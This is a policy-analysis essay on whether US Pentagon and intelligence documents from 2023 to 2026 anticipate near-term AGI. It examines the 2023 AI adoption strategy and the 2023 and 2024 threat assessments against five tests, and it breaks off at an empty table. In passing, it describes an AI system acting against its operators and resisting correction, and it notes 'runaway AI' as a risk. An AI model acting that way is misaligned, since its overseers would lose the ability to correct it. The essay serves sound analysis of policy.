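# Near-term AGI in US defense and intelligence strategies, 2023 to 2026

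## The documents, the agencies and what would count as expecting AGI

Since 2023, the US Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies have regularly published strategies, memos, threat assessments and budget requests on artificial intelligence. Over the same period, people at the leading AI companies have talked more openly about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Several of those companies became defense suppliers in 2025, and Congress then ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI. It is harder to establish whether defense and intelligence officials themselves expect AGI. The evidence is mostly the wording of government papers, which come from offices that have different jobs and plan over different time spans.

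Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy or the balance of power would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. It is defined by its effects on the world, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do, so either could come without the other. A system that was superb at breaking into computer networks and poor at everything else might still upset the balance of power, while an AGI that cost too much to run might change little for years. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and the companies that train such models are called frontier labs. An official who asked for "frontier models" in 2023 was therefore asking for much weaker systems than one who used the same words in 2026.

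### Who writes what, and for whom

The Pentagon currently has two names. On September 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), that lets the department and its Secretary use "Department of War" and "Secretary of War" as secondary titles in letters, public statements and other non-statutory documents. The old names stay in force wherever a statute uses them, so a January 2026 memo from the Department of War and a December 2025 law addressed to the Secretary of Defense concern the same department. On July 22, 2026, AP reported in *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill* (2026), the House passed a bill that would make the new name the legal one. A Senate committee put a similar provision in its own bill, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress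 to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*, and in late October the Pentagon's chief spokesman was still urging lawmakers to keep it in the final text.

The Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption across the department, issues the Pentagon's AI strategies and memos, which set aims and give orders. The CDAO's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), allows the office's chief to make policy for the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. Such policy doesn't bind anyone outside the department, and a later Secretary can withdraw it. The strategies and memos have no standard time span, so their drafters choose one or leave it out.

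The authority of a CDAO paper depends partly on the office's place in the Pentagon hierarchy. Under the office's charter, its chief reported directly to the Secretary, but the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) says the chief reported to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which the report calls "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the CDAO's predecessor, took the move as a message to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters took the opposite view, because researchers and the people who field AI would now work in one organization and move faster. Since the move, the Secretary's signature on an AI document has carried more authority than the CDAO's.

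Different rules apply to the intelligence agencies, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates. The U.S. Code's *National intelligence strategy* section requires the director to write a strategy every four years and to analyze factors that may affect the agencies' work over the next ten. The neighboring section requires the director to submit the Annual Threat Assessment, a report on worldwide threats, to the intelligence and armed services committees of Congress by the first Monday in February. (The 2026 edition appeared on March 18.) The assessment is not binding. It gives the agencies' judgment of what foreign governments, armed groups and new technologies might do to the United States, so there is little reason for it to describe what American agencies plan to do with AI. It also tends to look only a short way ahead. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2021)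 described its subject as threats "during the next year".

Congress sets defense policy and authorizes spending each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), whose orders bind the Secretary in a way that no strategy does. The most relevant order here is in the fiscal 2026 act, which directed the Secretary to create an AI Futures Steering Committee to shape strategy for advanced AI and identify the resources it needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The same section defines AGI. The NDAA does not provide money, but it has historically been a fairly reliable sign of what Congress will later fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process.

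The Pentagon's spending plans appear in its budget request, which the comptroller leads the department in preparing. Each armed service and agency first drafts a five-year plan of what it needs, then prepares detailed estimates for the first of those years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the budget process. The results feed a projection called the Future Years Defense Program, which covers five years of funding and staffing and eight years of force structure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on that program. The fiscal 2026 edition therefore runs to 2030 for funding and to 2033 for ships, aircraft and units. Because the projection covers the whole department, a planner who expected AGI by 2030 would have had reason to account for it there.

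Budgets are slow to reflect a change in thinking, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) on the same process notes that the cycle typically begins more than two years before the money is spent. If Pentagon leaders had changed their minds about AI in the summer of 2025, the fiscal 2028 budget would have been the first to reflect the change from its earliest planning stage. Late additions can shorten the delay, but a budget that shows no change may only reflect plans made before leaders changed their minds.

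A line in a budget request shows only what the administration wanted, not what Congress decided. For fiscal 2027 the President asked for about $1.0727 trillion in the main defense spending bill, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total only $25 million lower. Within that total, however, the committee recommended almost $92 billion more than the discretionary request for munitions, drones, shipbuilding and other priorities of its own.

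### Rapid progress without the word

Officials can assume that AI will improve very fast without ever mentioning AGI. When the CDAO (2025) announced its move to the research side, it said the department's goal was to be an "AI-first enterprise" that quickly adopts "cutting-edge" AI from commercial suppliers. Nobody who thought AI had stalled would write that. But the statement contains no forecast. "Cutting-edge" will mean whatever the labs are selling when the contract comes up for renewal, so the department can keep up with progress without predicting where it will end.

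The presence or absence of the term "AGI" in a document is weak evidence of what an agency expects. People disagree about what counts as AGI, so two officials with identical expectations for 2028 might disagree about whether to call it AGI. Internal review can also affect the wording. The CDAO's charter requires full coordination of its formal instructions across the department, which gives every reviewing office a chance to soften a contentious sentence.

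Five tests do better.

1. Capability: do the writers name a level of ability beyond the systems of their own day? The comparison has to be with the date on the document, since an ability that no system had in 2023 may be an ordinary product by 2026.
2. Date: do they give a year or a range for when AI will reach that level? A deadline for buying or installing software is a weaker thing, because officials set deadlines to hurry their subordinates.
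3. Break: do they describe a departure from the existing trend, such as AI speeding up AI research so that each generation arrives sooner than the last? "Rapidly advancing" does not qualify. A straight line can be steep.
4. Commitment: do they assign money, posts or plans that make sense only if such systems arrive? Chatbot licenses and data centers fail here, since they pay off with today's models.
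5. Control: do they treat loss of human control as a hazard in its own right? That means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions and resisting correction, as distinct from an enemy's misuse of AI, a hacked system or a plain malfunction.

Of these tests, commitment ought to count for most, because statements are easy to make, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. An official who gave AGI a one in ten chance of arriving this decade could sensibly set up a committee to plan for it, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. A committee therefore shows that someone took the possibility seriously, while a budget rebuilt around the arrival of AGI would show that someone expected it.

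Unlike the other questions, the one about control shows what kind of future the writers have in mind more than how soon they expect it. An officer may worry about losing control of a narrow system next year and have no opinion on AGI, while an enthusiast may expect AGI by 2028 and not worry about control.

### Three readings and a worked example

Depending on the answers, a text can support one of three readings. On the incremental reading, AI is a tool that gradually improves existing military or intelligence work. The CDAO's *Organization* page fits this reading well. It describes the office's mission as speeding up adoption of data, analytics and AI "to enable decision advantage", which means helping commanders make the decisions they already make, but better and faster than an opponent.

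A text is classed as fast but open-ended progress if it clearly expects large, quick improvements and organizes for speed, but never says what the improvements amount to. The "AI-first enterprise" statement is in this category.

The standard for expected transformation is much higher. A document must name AGI, an equivalent, or effects on the scale of transformative AI, and support that with a date, a break in the trend or a real commitment. The claim that AI will "transform warfare" is not enough by itself, because it specifies no level of ability and someone thinking only of better targeting software could write it in good faith.

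A hypothetical strategy from 2024 might say, "By 2029 the Department will field AI agents able to do the work of a headquarters planning staff." This sentence would narrowly meet the capability test. Planning staffs do many kinds of mental work, well beyond what AI could do in 2024, but planning is still one occupation and not most cognitive tasks. The date would earn half credit because it is a deadline for fielding. The sentence doesn't imply a break, since steady improvement might be enough to produce such agents. It also wouldn't count as a commitment, despite the words "will field", because it assigns no money or posts. It would count if the same document abolished planning-staff positions from 2029, since those cuts would be reckless unless the agents worked. The sentence doesn't address control, and adding a line about officers keeping an off switch wouldn't change that, because off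 switches are also for malfunctions.

That puts the sentence toward the upper end of the category for fast but open-ended progress. A skeptic could read it as incremental, since staffs already use planning software and this would be more of it. I don't think we can settle this from the sentence alone; we would need to read the pages around it.

### What the method cannot reach

Some of the record is secret. By law the threat assessment must be unclassified, with a classified annex allowed only to protect sources and methods. A bare judgment that AGI was likely by some year would therefore belong in the unclassified text, unless publishing it would reveal how the agencies had reached it. But the agencies also write classified papers with no public version, and an AGI forecast could appear in one of those. The budget is even more opaque. Congress has required an unclassified version of the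 five-year projection since the fiscal 2018 NDAA, yet the Congressional Research Service reports that the actual data remain classified. A public budget that fails the commitment test is therefore only weak evidence that the whole budget fails it.

A strategy that has to suit the Army, the Navy and a dozen agencies for several years will be vague on purpose, and it may combine the views of drafters who disagreed. Vague wording is compatible with all three readings, so the text can't be used to choose between them.

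Documents that do not mention AGI are the hardest to interpret. Officials who leave it out may think it will never come, or that it will come after the period they were asked about. They may also regard it as another office's subject, or have put their view in a classified paper. A document should therefore count as rejecting AGI only if it explicitly expresses doubt.

We can judge how much an omission reveals by looking at how the same officials treat other subjects. In her opening statement on the 2026 threat assessment, printed in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), Director Tulsi Gabbard forecast that the number of missiles able to threaten the US homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, nine years later. Missile programs are far easier to project than AI research, so the absence of a similar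 figure for AI would not prove much. But a rule against looking past the coming year could not explain it.

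## The Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy

On November 2, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks released the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023). The department's security reviewers had cleared the text on June 27, and officials had meant to publish it by the end of the summer, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023). ChatGPT had then been public for about seven months. By the time reporters saw the strategy, Hicks had set up a task force on generative AI (software that produces text, code or images), the White House had issued an executive order on AI safety, and Vice President Kamala Harris had gone to London for an AI summit. The strategy therefore reflects what the Pentagon was willing to publish in early summer, before much of that year's debate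 about general-purpose AI.

### What it replaced, and why

The 2023 strategy replaced the Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. The 2018 AI strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, and predicted that AI would "transform every industry". It also made a single organization, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the focal point of the effort. The center would choose pressing military problems, build prototypes with companies and universities, and supply everyone else with shared data, tools and standards.

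According to the Department of Defense's *Executive Summary*, the 2020 strategy aimed to make the department a "data-centric organization" whose data would be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. Its one prediction about AI was that labeled training data and the models built from them would increasingly become the department's most valuable digital assets.

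Craig Martell, who ran the CDAO in 2023, explained the change of course at the launch. In 2018 the center had set out to build a central pipeline for machine learning, meaning the tools for training, testing, releasing and monitoring models. That made sense then, he said in Breaking Defense's *DoD releases new AI adoption strategy building on industry advancements* (2023), because industry hadn't yet worked out how to sell one. By 2022 every major vendor sold one, so the Pentagon no longer needed to build its own, and the CDAO had absorbed the center. The 2018 plan had gone out of date in four years, which may help explain why the new strategy makes so few predictions.

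The 2023 strategy is also more cautious than its predecessor in other ways. It does not define AI, and it contains nothing as sweeping as the earlier line about every industry. Its foreword opens with the claim that the department has been investing in AI for more than 60 years, which presents AI as a familiar technology that now needs to spread.

### How the strategy was supposed to work

The goal is decision advantage, which the drafters define as a competitive condition with five outcomes:

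- awareness and understanding of the battlespace
- force planning that can adapt
- fast, precise and resilient "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it)
- supply and support that hold up under pressure
- efficient business operations

Militaries already do all of these things. Hicks said the Pentagon was adopting AI because it gives "even better decision advantage than we already have today" (MeriTalk, 2023). The strategy also stresses that this advantage depends on hundreds or thousands of decisions by staff far from the front line, so a better spare-parts forecast could count toward it as well as a better target list.

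The strategy presents the prerequisites for AI as a pyramid called the AI Hierarchy of Needs, with quality data at the base, analytics and metrics in the middle, and Responsible AI at the top. Responsible AI is the department's name for designing and using AI according to its ethical principles. Martell told reporters that without high-quality data both analytics and AI were "a fool's errand". He added that the order was logical and not a timetable, so work on all the layers could go ahead at once. The two lower layers would be useful even to an organization that used no AI. The strategy's only appendix covers data quality and includes questions such as how often recorded values match the truth and whether a data set contains duplicates.

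The strategy derives six goals from the pyramid: better data management, useful tools for business and combat, governance with fewer policy barriers, shared infrastructure, outside partnerships, and a workforce with more digital skills. Most of these are routine administrative work, though on a huge scale. The infrastructure was to stay "federated", meaning the services and agencies keep separate systems but follow common standards so the systems can work together.

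The strategy sets an order of preference for acquiring software, "adopt-buy-create". An office should first look for software that another part of the department already has. If there is none, it should buy from the market, under contracts that preserve the department's rights to its own data and avoid locking it in to one vendor. It should create software only for defense-specific missions that no existing product can serve, such as real-time programs embedded in military hardware. The department expected to test and accredit commercial models and then customize them.

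This order assumes that the important advances will come from outside the department. At the launch, Hicks described the department's task as adopting other people's innovations wherever they added the most military value. A few months later, Martell told The Washington Times (2024) that he was not convinced by in-house models, because businesses would always be at the cutting edge. If that is right, the department needs to be a quick and demanding customer and has less need for its own view of where the technology is going.

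The strategy left execution to the armed services, combatant commands and agencies. Each had 60 days to name an office responsible for the strategy and could then carry it out in ways that suited its own data and missions. The CDAO coordinated the work through a council of senior officials and reviewed progress every year. Martell argued that the services had "wildly different needs" and were at very different stages. The uneven spread of AI projects gives his argument some support. According to a government tally in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden executive order* (2023), the department had more than 685 AI projects under way in early 2021, including at least 232 in the Army and at least 33 in the Marine Corps.

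The one exception was that components were to centralize some AI development platforms, because few people could customize safe and reliable AI systems. In Defense One's *DOD's new AI and data strategy gives industry a challenge* (2023), Martell said the biggest challenge was stopping companies from locking the department's data in silos. He said he had held fruitful talks with Palantir, Google, Oracle and Microsoft, a list that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The talks were about sharing data, and the Pentagon knew three of the four companies mainly for cloud services, databases and analytics.

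### What the drafters assumed about AI progress

The strategy repeatedly stresses speed, mostly the speed of the department itself. It calls for deployment to be measured in hours or days instead of months or years. It describes AI as arriving through "iterative technology advancements", with the department adopting each improvement as it came.

The strategy says the department would manage risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment powered by campaigns of learning". The surrounding sentences concern the technical vulnerabilities that appear as AI spreads through an organization, along with stability, security and bias. In that context, the statement is ordinary software engineering advice to release early, watch for faults and fix them. Martell made the broader argument in the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), saying that "what wins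 today might not win tomorrow". He explained that the strategy therefore didn't list AI weapons or tools that would beat an adversary, and concentrated on the organization that would have to field them.

The strategy illustrates its method with a modest example. Someone asks for an advanced decision-support model that can run repeated variations on a scenario. The strategy suggests that, in the near term, that person could field a simpler analytics dashboard, get a clearer view of the current situation and learn to ask better questions. This is good project management because it produces something useful quickly and improves the data along the way. It also treats the dashboard and the advanced model as stages in a gradual progression. The example does not address a system that can do a large part of the analyst's job as soon as it arrives.

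In a passage on risk management near its end, the strategy says that widespread adoption by the United States and its competitors, along with the "nonlinear evolution of these technologies", creates "unique foresight challenges, especially for resource planning". It does not explain "nonlinear", which could mean acceleration, sudden jumps separated by quiet years, or progress from unexpected directions. It calls on components to find ways of funding and assessing projects that give leaders as much flexibility as possible. The next sentence returns to the strategy's usual theme, describing each software release as reducing risk "incrementally".

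The Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy says demand for computing power "will grow exponentially as adoption scales". This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the strategy attributes the growth to wider use inside the department. It does not mention the growth in computing power that companies were using to train each new generation of models.

The strategy never uses the words "generative", "large language" or "general intelligence". It uses "foundational models" in describing the pyramid's middle layer, but to mean the basic models and charts that help a leader understand a subject. AI researchers were by then using "foundation model" for the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The strategy also gives no date for any future AI capability. The closest it comes to a time horizon is the phrase "this decisive decade", which refers to competition with China and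 other rivals.

### What Hicks and Martell said about generative AI

At the launch, Hicks said the strategy included updates to account for recent advances in generative AI, as Nextgov's *DOD's new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption* reports. In the same sentence she mentioned federated systems and decentralized data management, which the strategy discusses at length. For generative AI, she must have meant the passages on buying and customizing commercial models, which would cover chatbots but don't name them. Her briefing is a better guide than the strategy to what the Pentagon thought of generative AI.

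Hicks said that most commercial products built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles. According to Defense One, the main reason was a lack of control over the data that goes into these products. But Hicks also said that officials had found more than 180 uses in which the tools could help under human oversight, including writing and debugging software, speeding up assessments of battle damage, and summarizing public and classified documents. She told reporters that some components had been working on their own language models since before ChatGPT became popular. They had trained these models on Pentagon data, and some staff were already using them in their regular work.

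Debugging code, judging bomb damage and summarizing intelligence are very different jobs, but a single kind of system could help with all three. That breadth was new with language models. Press accounts of the launch contain no remark from Hicks or Martell about where it might lead. *U.S. Department of Defense Releases New AI Strategy to Accelerate AI Adoption* (McKay, 2023) reports that when someone asked about competition with China, Martell replied that officials should judge AI one use at a time and not assume that it offered broad solutions. This was sound advice for the products of 2023, but it also made it harder to notice that the number of uses was growing quickly.

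Hicks's August memo creating the generative AI task force contains a clearer statement about what AI could do than anything in the strategy. The memo, quoted by Inside Defense, described AI-generated content as having a detail and apparent coherence "that would have previously required human authorship". Hicks signed it within about two months of the strategy's clearance.

Martell's best-known worry was about disinformation, not very capable systems. Earlier in 2023 he had said he was "scared to death" of ChatGPT, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Explores Generative AI Utility in Combat*. He explained that ChatGPT wrote so fluently that people believed it when it was wrong, which made it a perfect tool for disinformation.

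The launch produced one date, 2025. Outside experts had warned that the US military needed to be "AI-ready" by then, and Hicks told DefenseScoop that the strategy was a key part of getting there. She also said that unpredictable funding from Congress made it hard to project when the department would be ready. The date was a deadline for the Pentagon and, on this evidence, not a prediction by Hicks or the experts of what AI would be able to do in 2025.

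### How it does on the five tests

The strategy fails the capability and date tests. It mentions "next generation capabilities" for joint warfighting without describing them. Everything it does describe, from dashboards to decision-support models, existed in some form by 2023.

The 2023 strategy deserves some credit for the phrase "nonlinear evolution," which recognizes that a straight-line projection could be misleading. But the strategy doesn't explain what would cause a break in the trend or how large it might be, so a Navy planner could have agreed with the phrase without changing any plans.

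The strategy more clearly fails to commit resources to near-term AGI. It assigns no money. Its orders would take a lot of work to follow, but the clean data and shared platforms they require would be useful with the AI of 2023 or with no AI at all. The same is true of its staffing plans, which mention retraining staff as data architects, data stewards and user experience designers.

The 2023 strategy does not discuss loss of control. It lists bias, theft by adversaries, privacy and technical vulnerabilities as concerns, and it repeats the department's commitment to "governable" AI without addressing systems that resist correction. At the launch, Hicks promised that humans would remain responsible for lethal force and in control of every decision about nuclear weapons. That promise concerns who has authority, and officials could make it while expecting very little from AI. The 2018 strategy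 went slightly further, promising attention to "both near- and long-term AI safety" and research on unexpected behavior, including effects that emerge when several systems interact.

The incremental reading fits the 2023 strategy best, because the strategy most clearly predicts improvements in the department's own data and habits. Its passage about nonlinearity and frequent references to speed give some support for classing it as fast but open-ended progress. It can't be classed as rejecting AGI, because it expresses no doubt about AGI.

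### Whether it was right to avoid forecasts

Martell had a good argument for leaving out a forecast. The Pentagon was not at the frontier of AI research, so any forecast it published would have been less informed than the companies' own. A departmentwide strategy also takes a long time to write and clear. This one was released four months after clearance, and a paragraph written in June about the state of language models would have looked dated by November. The 2018 strategy had shown the risk of planning around a particular picture of the market. A department that can find its own data, test a product and sign a contract quickly is better prepared for almost any future, including one with AGI.

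In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory introduced its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, on the military's unclassified network. It had 80,000 users within three months and reached 700,000 before the program closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The laboratory could do this without waiting for a central plan or a forecast, which gives some support to the case for decentralization, although building its own chatbot conflicted somewhat with the rule that put creating software last. The data half of the strategy has also lasted. The Department of the Air Force's 2026 *DAF Data Strategy* still cites it as guidance, alongside a new departmentwide data strategy that was pending at the time.

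In January 2024, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, cited the creation of the CDAO and the recent strategy updates among the steps the department had taken to field new technology, according to Air Education and Training Command. He was describing his own department's work two months after the strategy's launch, so his account is better evidence of what officials hoped for than of results.

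Fast adaptation only works for things the department can get quickly. A component can license a chatbot in months, but secure data centers, classified networks that can run large models, and cleared staff who can evaluate those models take much longer, and the slow budget cycle adds to the delay. The strategy acknowledges this problem, singling out resource planning as the area where foresight is hardest. But its answer is flexibility, and Congress controls much of that. On the day the strategy was launched, Hicks complained that she couldn't count on getting appropriations on time.

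General-purpose models also fit poorly with the strategy's account of AI adoption. The pyramid starts from the department's own data because most military AI before 2023 needed a carefully labeled data set for each task. Language models came already trained, mostly on public text, and could help with many tasks before the department had cleaned its own data. Good data still mattered for getting reliable answers about military subjects, but adoption no longer had to start there. If one model can serve hundreds of offices, having each component evaluate it separately also repeats much of the same testing.

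In *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI*, Klare (2023) argued that the strategy overwhelmingly emphasized speed despite claiming to balance it with safety. He also wrote that some senior officials acknowledged that decentralization would weaken their ability to enforce standards. He supports this with Hicks's remark that commercial language models were immature, but that remark is about the products, not who approves them. His worry is still reasonable, because a weakness in a widely used model would affect every component that had adopted it, and the strategy gave no single office the job of looking for such weaknesses.

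*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, reports that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, has since said the department historically under-deployed AI. Michael is now in charge of the CDAO, so his complaint is partly a case for his own program, but it does identify a weakness in the main purpose of the 2023 strategy, which was adoption. The Department of War's January 2026 memo took a different approach, predicting in its first paragraph that AI would redefine military affairs within a decade. Slow adoption would not show that the 2023 strategy needed such a forecast, however, since old networks, contracting rules and late budgets could have held the department back even if its leaders had predicted the future correctly.

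To prepare for general-purpose models, the strategy could have described two or three possible rates of progress, without predicting which was right, and asked each component which of its slow purchases would look wrong under the fastest one. The strategy promised further guidance and an annual review, either of which could have included this exercise. As published, it left each component to decide what "nonlinear" meant for its budget.

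## Intelligence assessments of AI in 2023 and 2024

The Pentagon, as a customer, had a reasonable excuse for not forecasting AI in 2023, but the intelligence agencies did not, because their job is to give warning. The 2023 and 2024 editions of their Annual Threat Assessment are 40 pages each. The agencies stopped adding information to the first on January 18, 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to the second on January 22, 2024, ten months after the release of the much stronger GPT-4. If language models had changed the agencies' views by then, the 2024 edition should discuss AI differently from the 2023 edition.

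### The 2023 assessment

The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2023 Annual Threat Assessment mentions AI only twice. The first mention, in the last bullet of the China chapter, under influence operations, is a single sentence reporting that China was rapidly improving its AI and big-data analysis and that these "could expand beyond domestic use". The second is on page 26, in a passage of about 500 words called "Developments in Technology". The passage is in a chapter of additional topics that also covers migration, organized crime and terrorism, while climate change and health security have their own chapters.

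In the technology passage, the agencies warned that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes". They predicted that emerging technologies would converge and probably produce breakthroughs "not foreseeable by examining narrow science and technology areas". These breakthroughs could quickly lead to asymmetric threats, meaning ways for a weaker opponent to hurt a stronger one. Their main example was the combination of high-performance computing, big data and machine learning, which they thought could have "broad yet unidentified consequences" for defense, the economy and political stability.

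This is a claim about why forecasts fail. An analyst who follows only computer chips, or only statistics, can understand that field perfectly and still be surprised when someone combines the two. The claim also fits the origin of language models fairly well, since companies built them by combining fast processors, huge collections of text and machine learning. But the agencies did not make that connection, and the 2023 text does not mention language models or generative AI.

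Most of the remaining passage concerns stolen data, genetic databases and supercomputers. The agencies counted 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers in China as of June 2022, against 128 in the United States. They cited these machines as a reason to expect technological surprise, because faster computers would help solve old research problems. The count is a poor guide to AI, though, because public supercomputer rankings depend on owners entering their machines, and companies that train AI models are not obliged to do so.

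### The 2024 assessment

A year later, AI was in many parts of the document. The U.S. Intelligence Community mentioned it in the foreword, in four parts of the China chapter, in the Russia chapter and in a passage on governments that harass their critics abroad. Most of these mentions describe what a particular government was doing:

- A Chinese state-owned company had signaled that it would put at least $13.7 billion into emerging industries, AI among them.
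- China's military was researching AI for missile guidance, for detecting and identifying targets, and for autonomous systems.
- China was experimenting with generative AI in influence operations, and Russia might use it to reach Western audiences.
- Over the next several years, governments would probably use generative AI against dissidents living in other countries.

The main discussion is a section of about 400 words called "Disruptive Technology" on pages 30 and 31, and roughly half of it is about AI alone. The agencies wrote that advances in machine learning were bringing AI into "its industrial age". They thought the economic effects could be very large for both "winners" and "followers". They also expected unintended consequences, including deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. They described generative AI as a way to discover and design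 other technologies, which could make a country more competitive.

The examples that follow are less dramatic. Chinese companies already led the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. Chinese researchers called generative AI "revolutionary" for drug discovery. Developing a new drug takes more than ten years and billions of dollars on average, and AI could shorten the process by predicting how a compound will behave in the body, so that laboratories spend less time on compounds that fail. Russia was making deepfakes and working on ones that could fool experts.

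*Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024) described accelerating advances in AI and biotechnology as a major focus of the assessment. That description is generous given the section's length, about one page in 40, but the assessment gave Congress much more on AI than the previous year's had.

The 2024 warning was milder in one respect. The section repeats the sentence about technologies developing faster than norms, but the norms now concern "civil liberties, privacy, and ethics", and the words about preventing dangerous outcomes are gone. It still predicts breakthroughs from converging technologies but no longer describes them as impossible to foresee from within one field. That description had been the agencies' clearest statement about the limits of their own foresight, and they dropped it as AI became more prominent in the assessment. The agencies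 may simply have been editing for length, and the foreword does list new technologies among the things that had become harder to forecast.

### What the wording assumes

The agencies came closest to describing transformative AI when they wrote that AI was entering its "industrial age," a phrase that echoes the industrial revolution. Since "its" refers to a stage in AI's own development, the natural meaning is that AI was moving from the laboratory into mass production, as cars did when factories replaced workshops. A technology can reach mass production without transforming the economy.

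By using the phrase "winners and followers", the agencies were also describing an economic race in which countries that fell behind would still get the technology, but later, and would pay more or earn less. Someone who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting lead would have written "winners and losers".

In both years the agencies also presented AI as one technology alongside biotechnology, and in 2024 they made bigger claims about biotechnology than about AI. They predicted that innovators in synthetic biology would probably hold "trillions of dollars in production capacity", and that the countries leading in biotechnology would influence the world economy "for generations". The passage on AI gives no dollar figure for its effects and no comparable time span. This ranking would have been odd if the agencies had thought that AI might soon do most cognitive work, including biotechnology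 research.

The dangers the agencies listed depend on people who want to do harm. A propagandist makes the deepfake, a hacker releases the virus, and a government or terrorist group uses the chemical weapon. By calling these consequences unintended, the agencies must have meant that AI developers did not intend them, since people who spread deepfakes do. On this view, better AI makes existing enemies more capable. Neither edition mentions the possibility that an AI system might itself act against the people running it.

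### What the directors told Congress

Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2023 assessment to the Senate on March 8. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2023), she did not raise AI until near the end of her statement, when she described it and digital repression as "two indirect threats" worth highlighting. She repeated the convergence passage in softer form, saying the breakthroughs would be "not as predictable".

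Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, then asked the five agency heads whether national security now had to include who wins in fields such as AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and advanced energy. All five agreed. Christopher Wray, the FBI director, called technology and economic security "inextricably intertwined with national security". Haines said companies now produced more and more of the critical innovations, so the agencies had to work with them to understand those innovations. Craig Martell said something similar about the Pentagon, but this is more awkward for an intelligence service, because agencies built to collect foreign secrets have no special advantage in forecasting AI if the best information about it is inside American companies.

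CIA director William Burns went furthest, telling the senators that the revolution in technology was the main arena of competition with China and also "the main determinant of our future as an intelligence service". The CIA had appointed its first chief technology officer, written its first agency-wide technology strategy, opened a mission center devoted largely to technology and created a fellowship program to bring in people from the private sector. These measures committed posts and staff to technology in general, and they would have been sensible even if AI had stopped improving.

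In 2024 the directors said more about AI itself. Haines said in *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) that foreign propagandists "no longer need to master a language" to produce believable false content, which was especially worrying in a year with more than 60 elections. She also said that President Xi Jinping was counting on AI, along with robotics and high-performance computing, to raise China's productivity. When Warner asked her about the bulk purchase of personal data in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024), she said that seemingly harmless data can become a serious privacy problem once someone combines it using AI tools.

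CyberScoop's *Intelligence officials warn pace of innovation in AI threatens US* (2024) reports that Wray told the same hearing the FBI was increasingly concerned about the theft of American AI models. A week earlier, authorities in California had arrested a Chinese national accused of stealing AI-related material from Google. Wray feared that China's already formidable hackers would use stolen models to improve their work. "If they steal our AI to power it," he said, "it makes words like 'force multiplier' sound like an understatement."

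Wray's warning goes beyond the written assessment, which covers Chinese theft of intellectual property in general. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. Wray was treating the models as strategic assets, and he thought they were good enough to make a large difference to a major power's hacking. The danger he described, though, was AI as a force multiplier that would let Chinese hackers do much more of what they already did.

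### The longer-range documents

The intelligence agencies had two other public documents that looked further ahead than the annual threat report, and one of them, *Global Trends 2040*, discusses AGI. The National Intelligence Council, which brings together the government's senior analysts, published it in March 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. (In 2025, ODNI closed the office that produced it.) The council described AI as a range, from narrow systems built for specific problems to artificial general intelligence that might one day match or exceed human understanding and learning. It expected AI applications to benefit almost every part of life by 2040. But the report gives no date for AGI, and none of its five scenarios for 2040 depends on AGI arriving.

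*Global Trends 2040* also briefly mentions "runaway AI" in a short passage on existential risks, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The council considered such events unlikely, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but still worth identifying in advance. The government's senior analysts therefore knew of the idea that people might lose control of AI and were willing to publish it two years before the 2023 assessment.

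The National Intelligence Strategy, which Haines released in August 2023, instead sets six goals for the agencies themselves, on matters such as recruitment, partnerships and resilience. It treats AI mainly as a tool that analysts should use to handle large amounts of data. It contains no forecast of human-level AI, although the law requires a ten-year outlook. The oldest of the public intelligence documents in force in 2024 therefore contained the most discussion of AGI.

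### The five tests

| Test | 2023 assessment | 2024 assessment |
|---|---|---|
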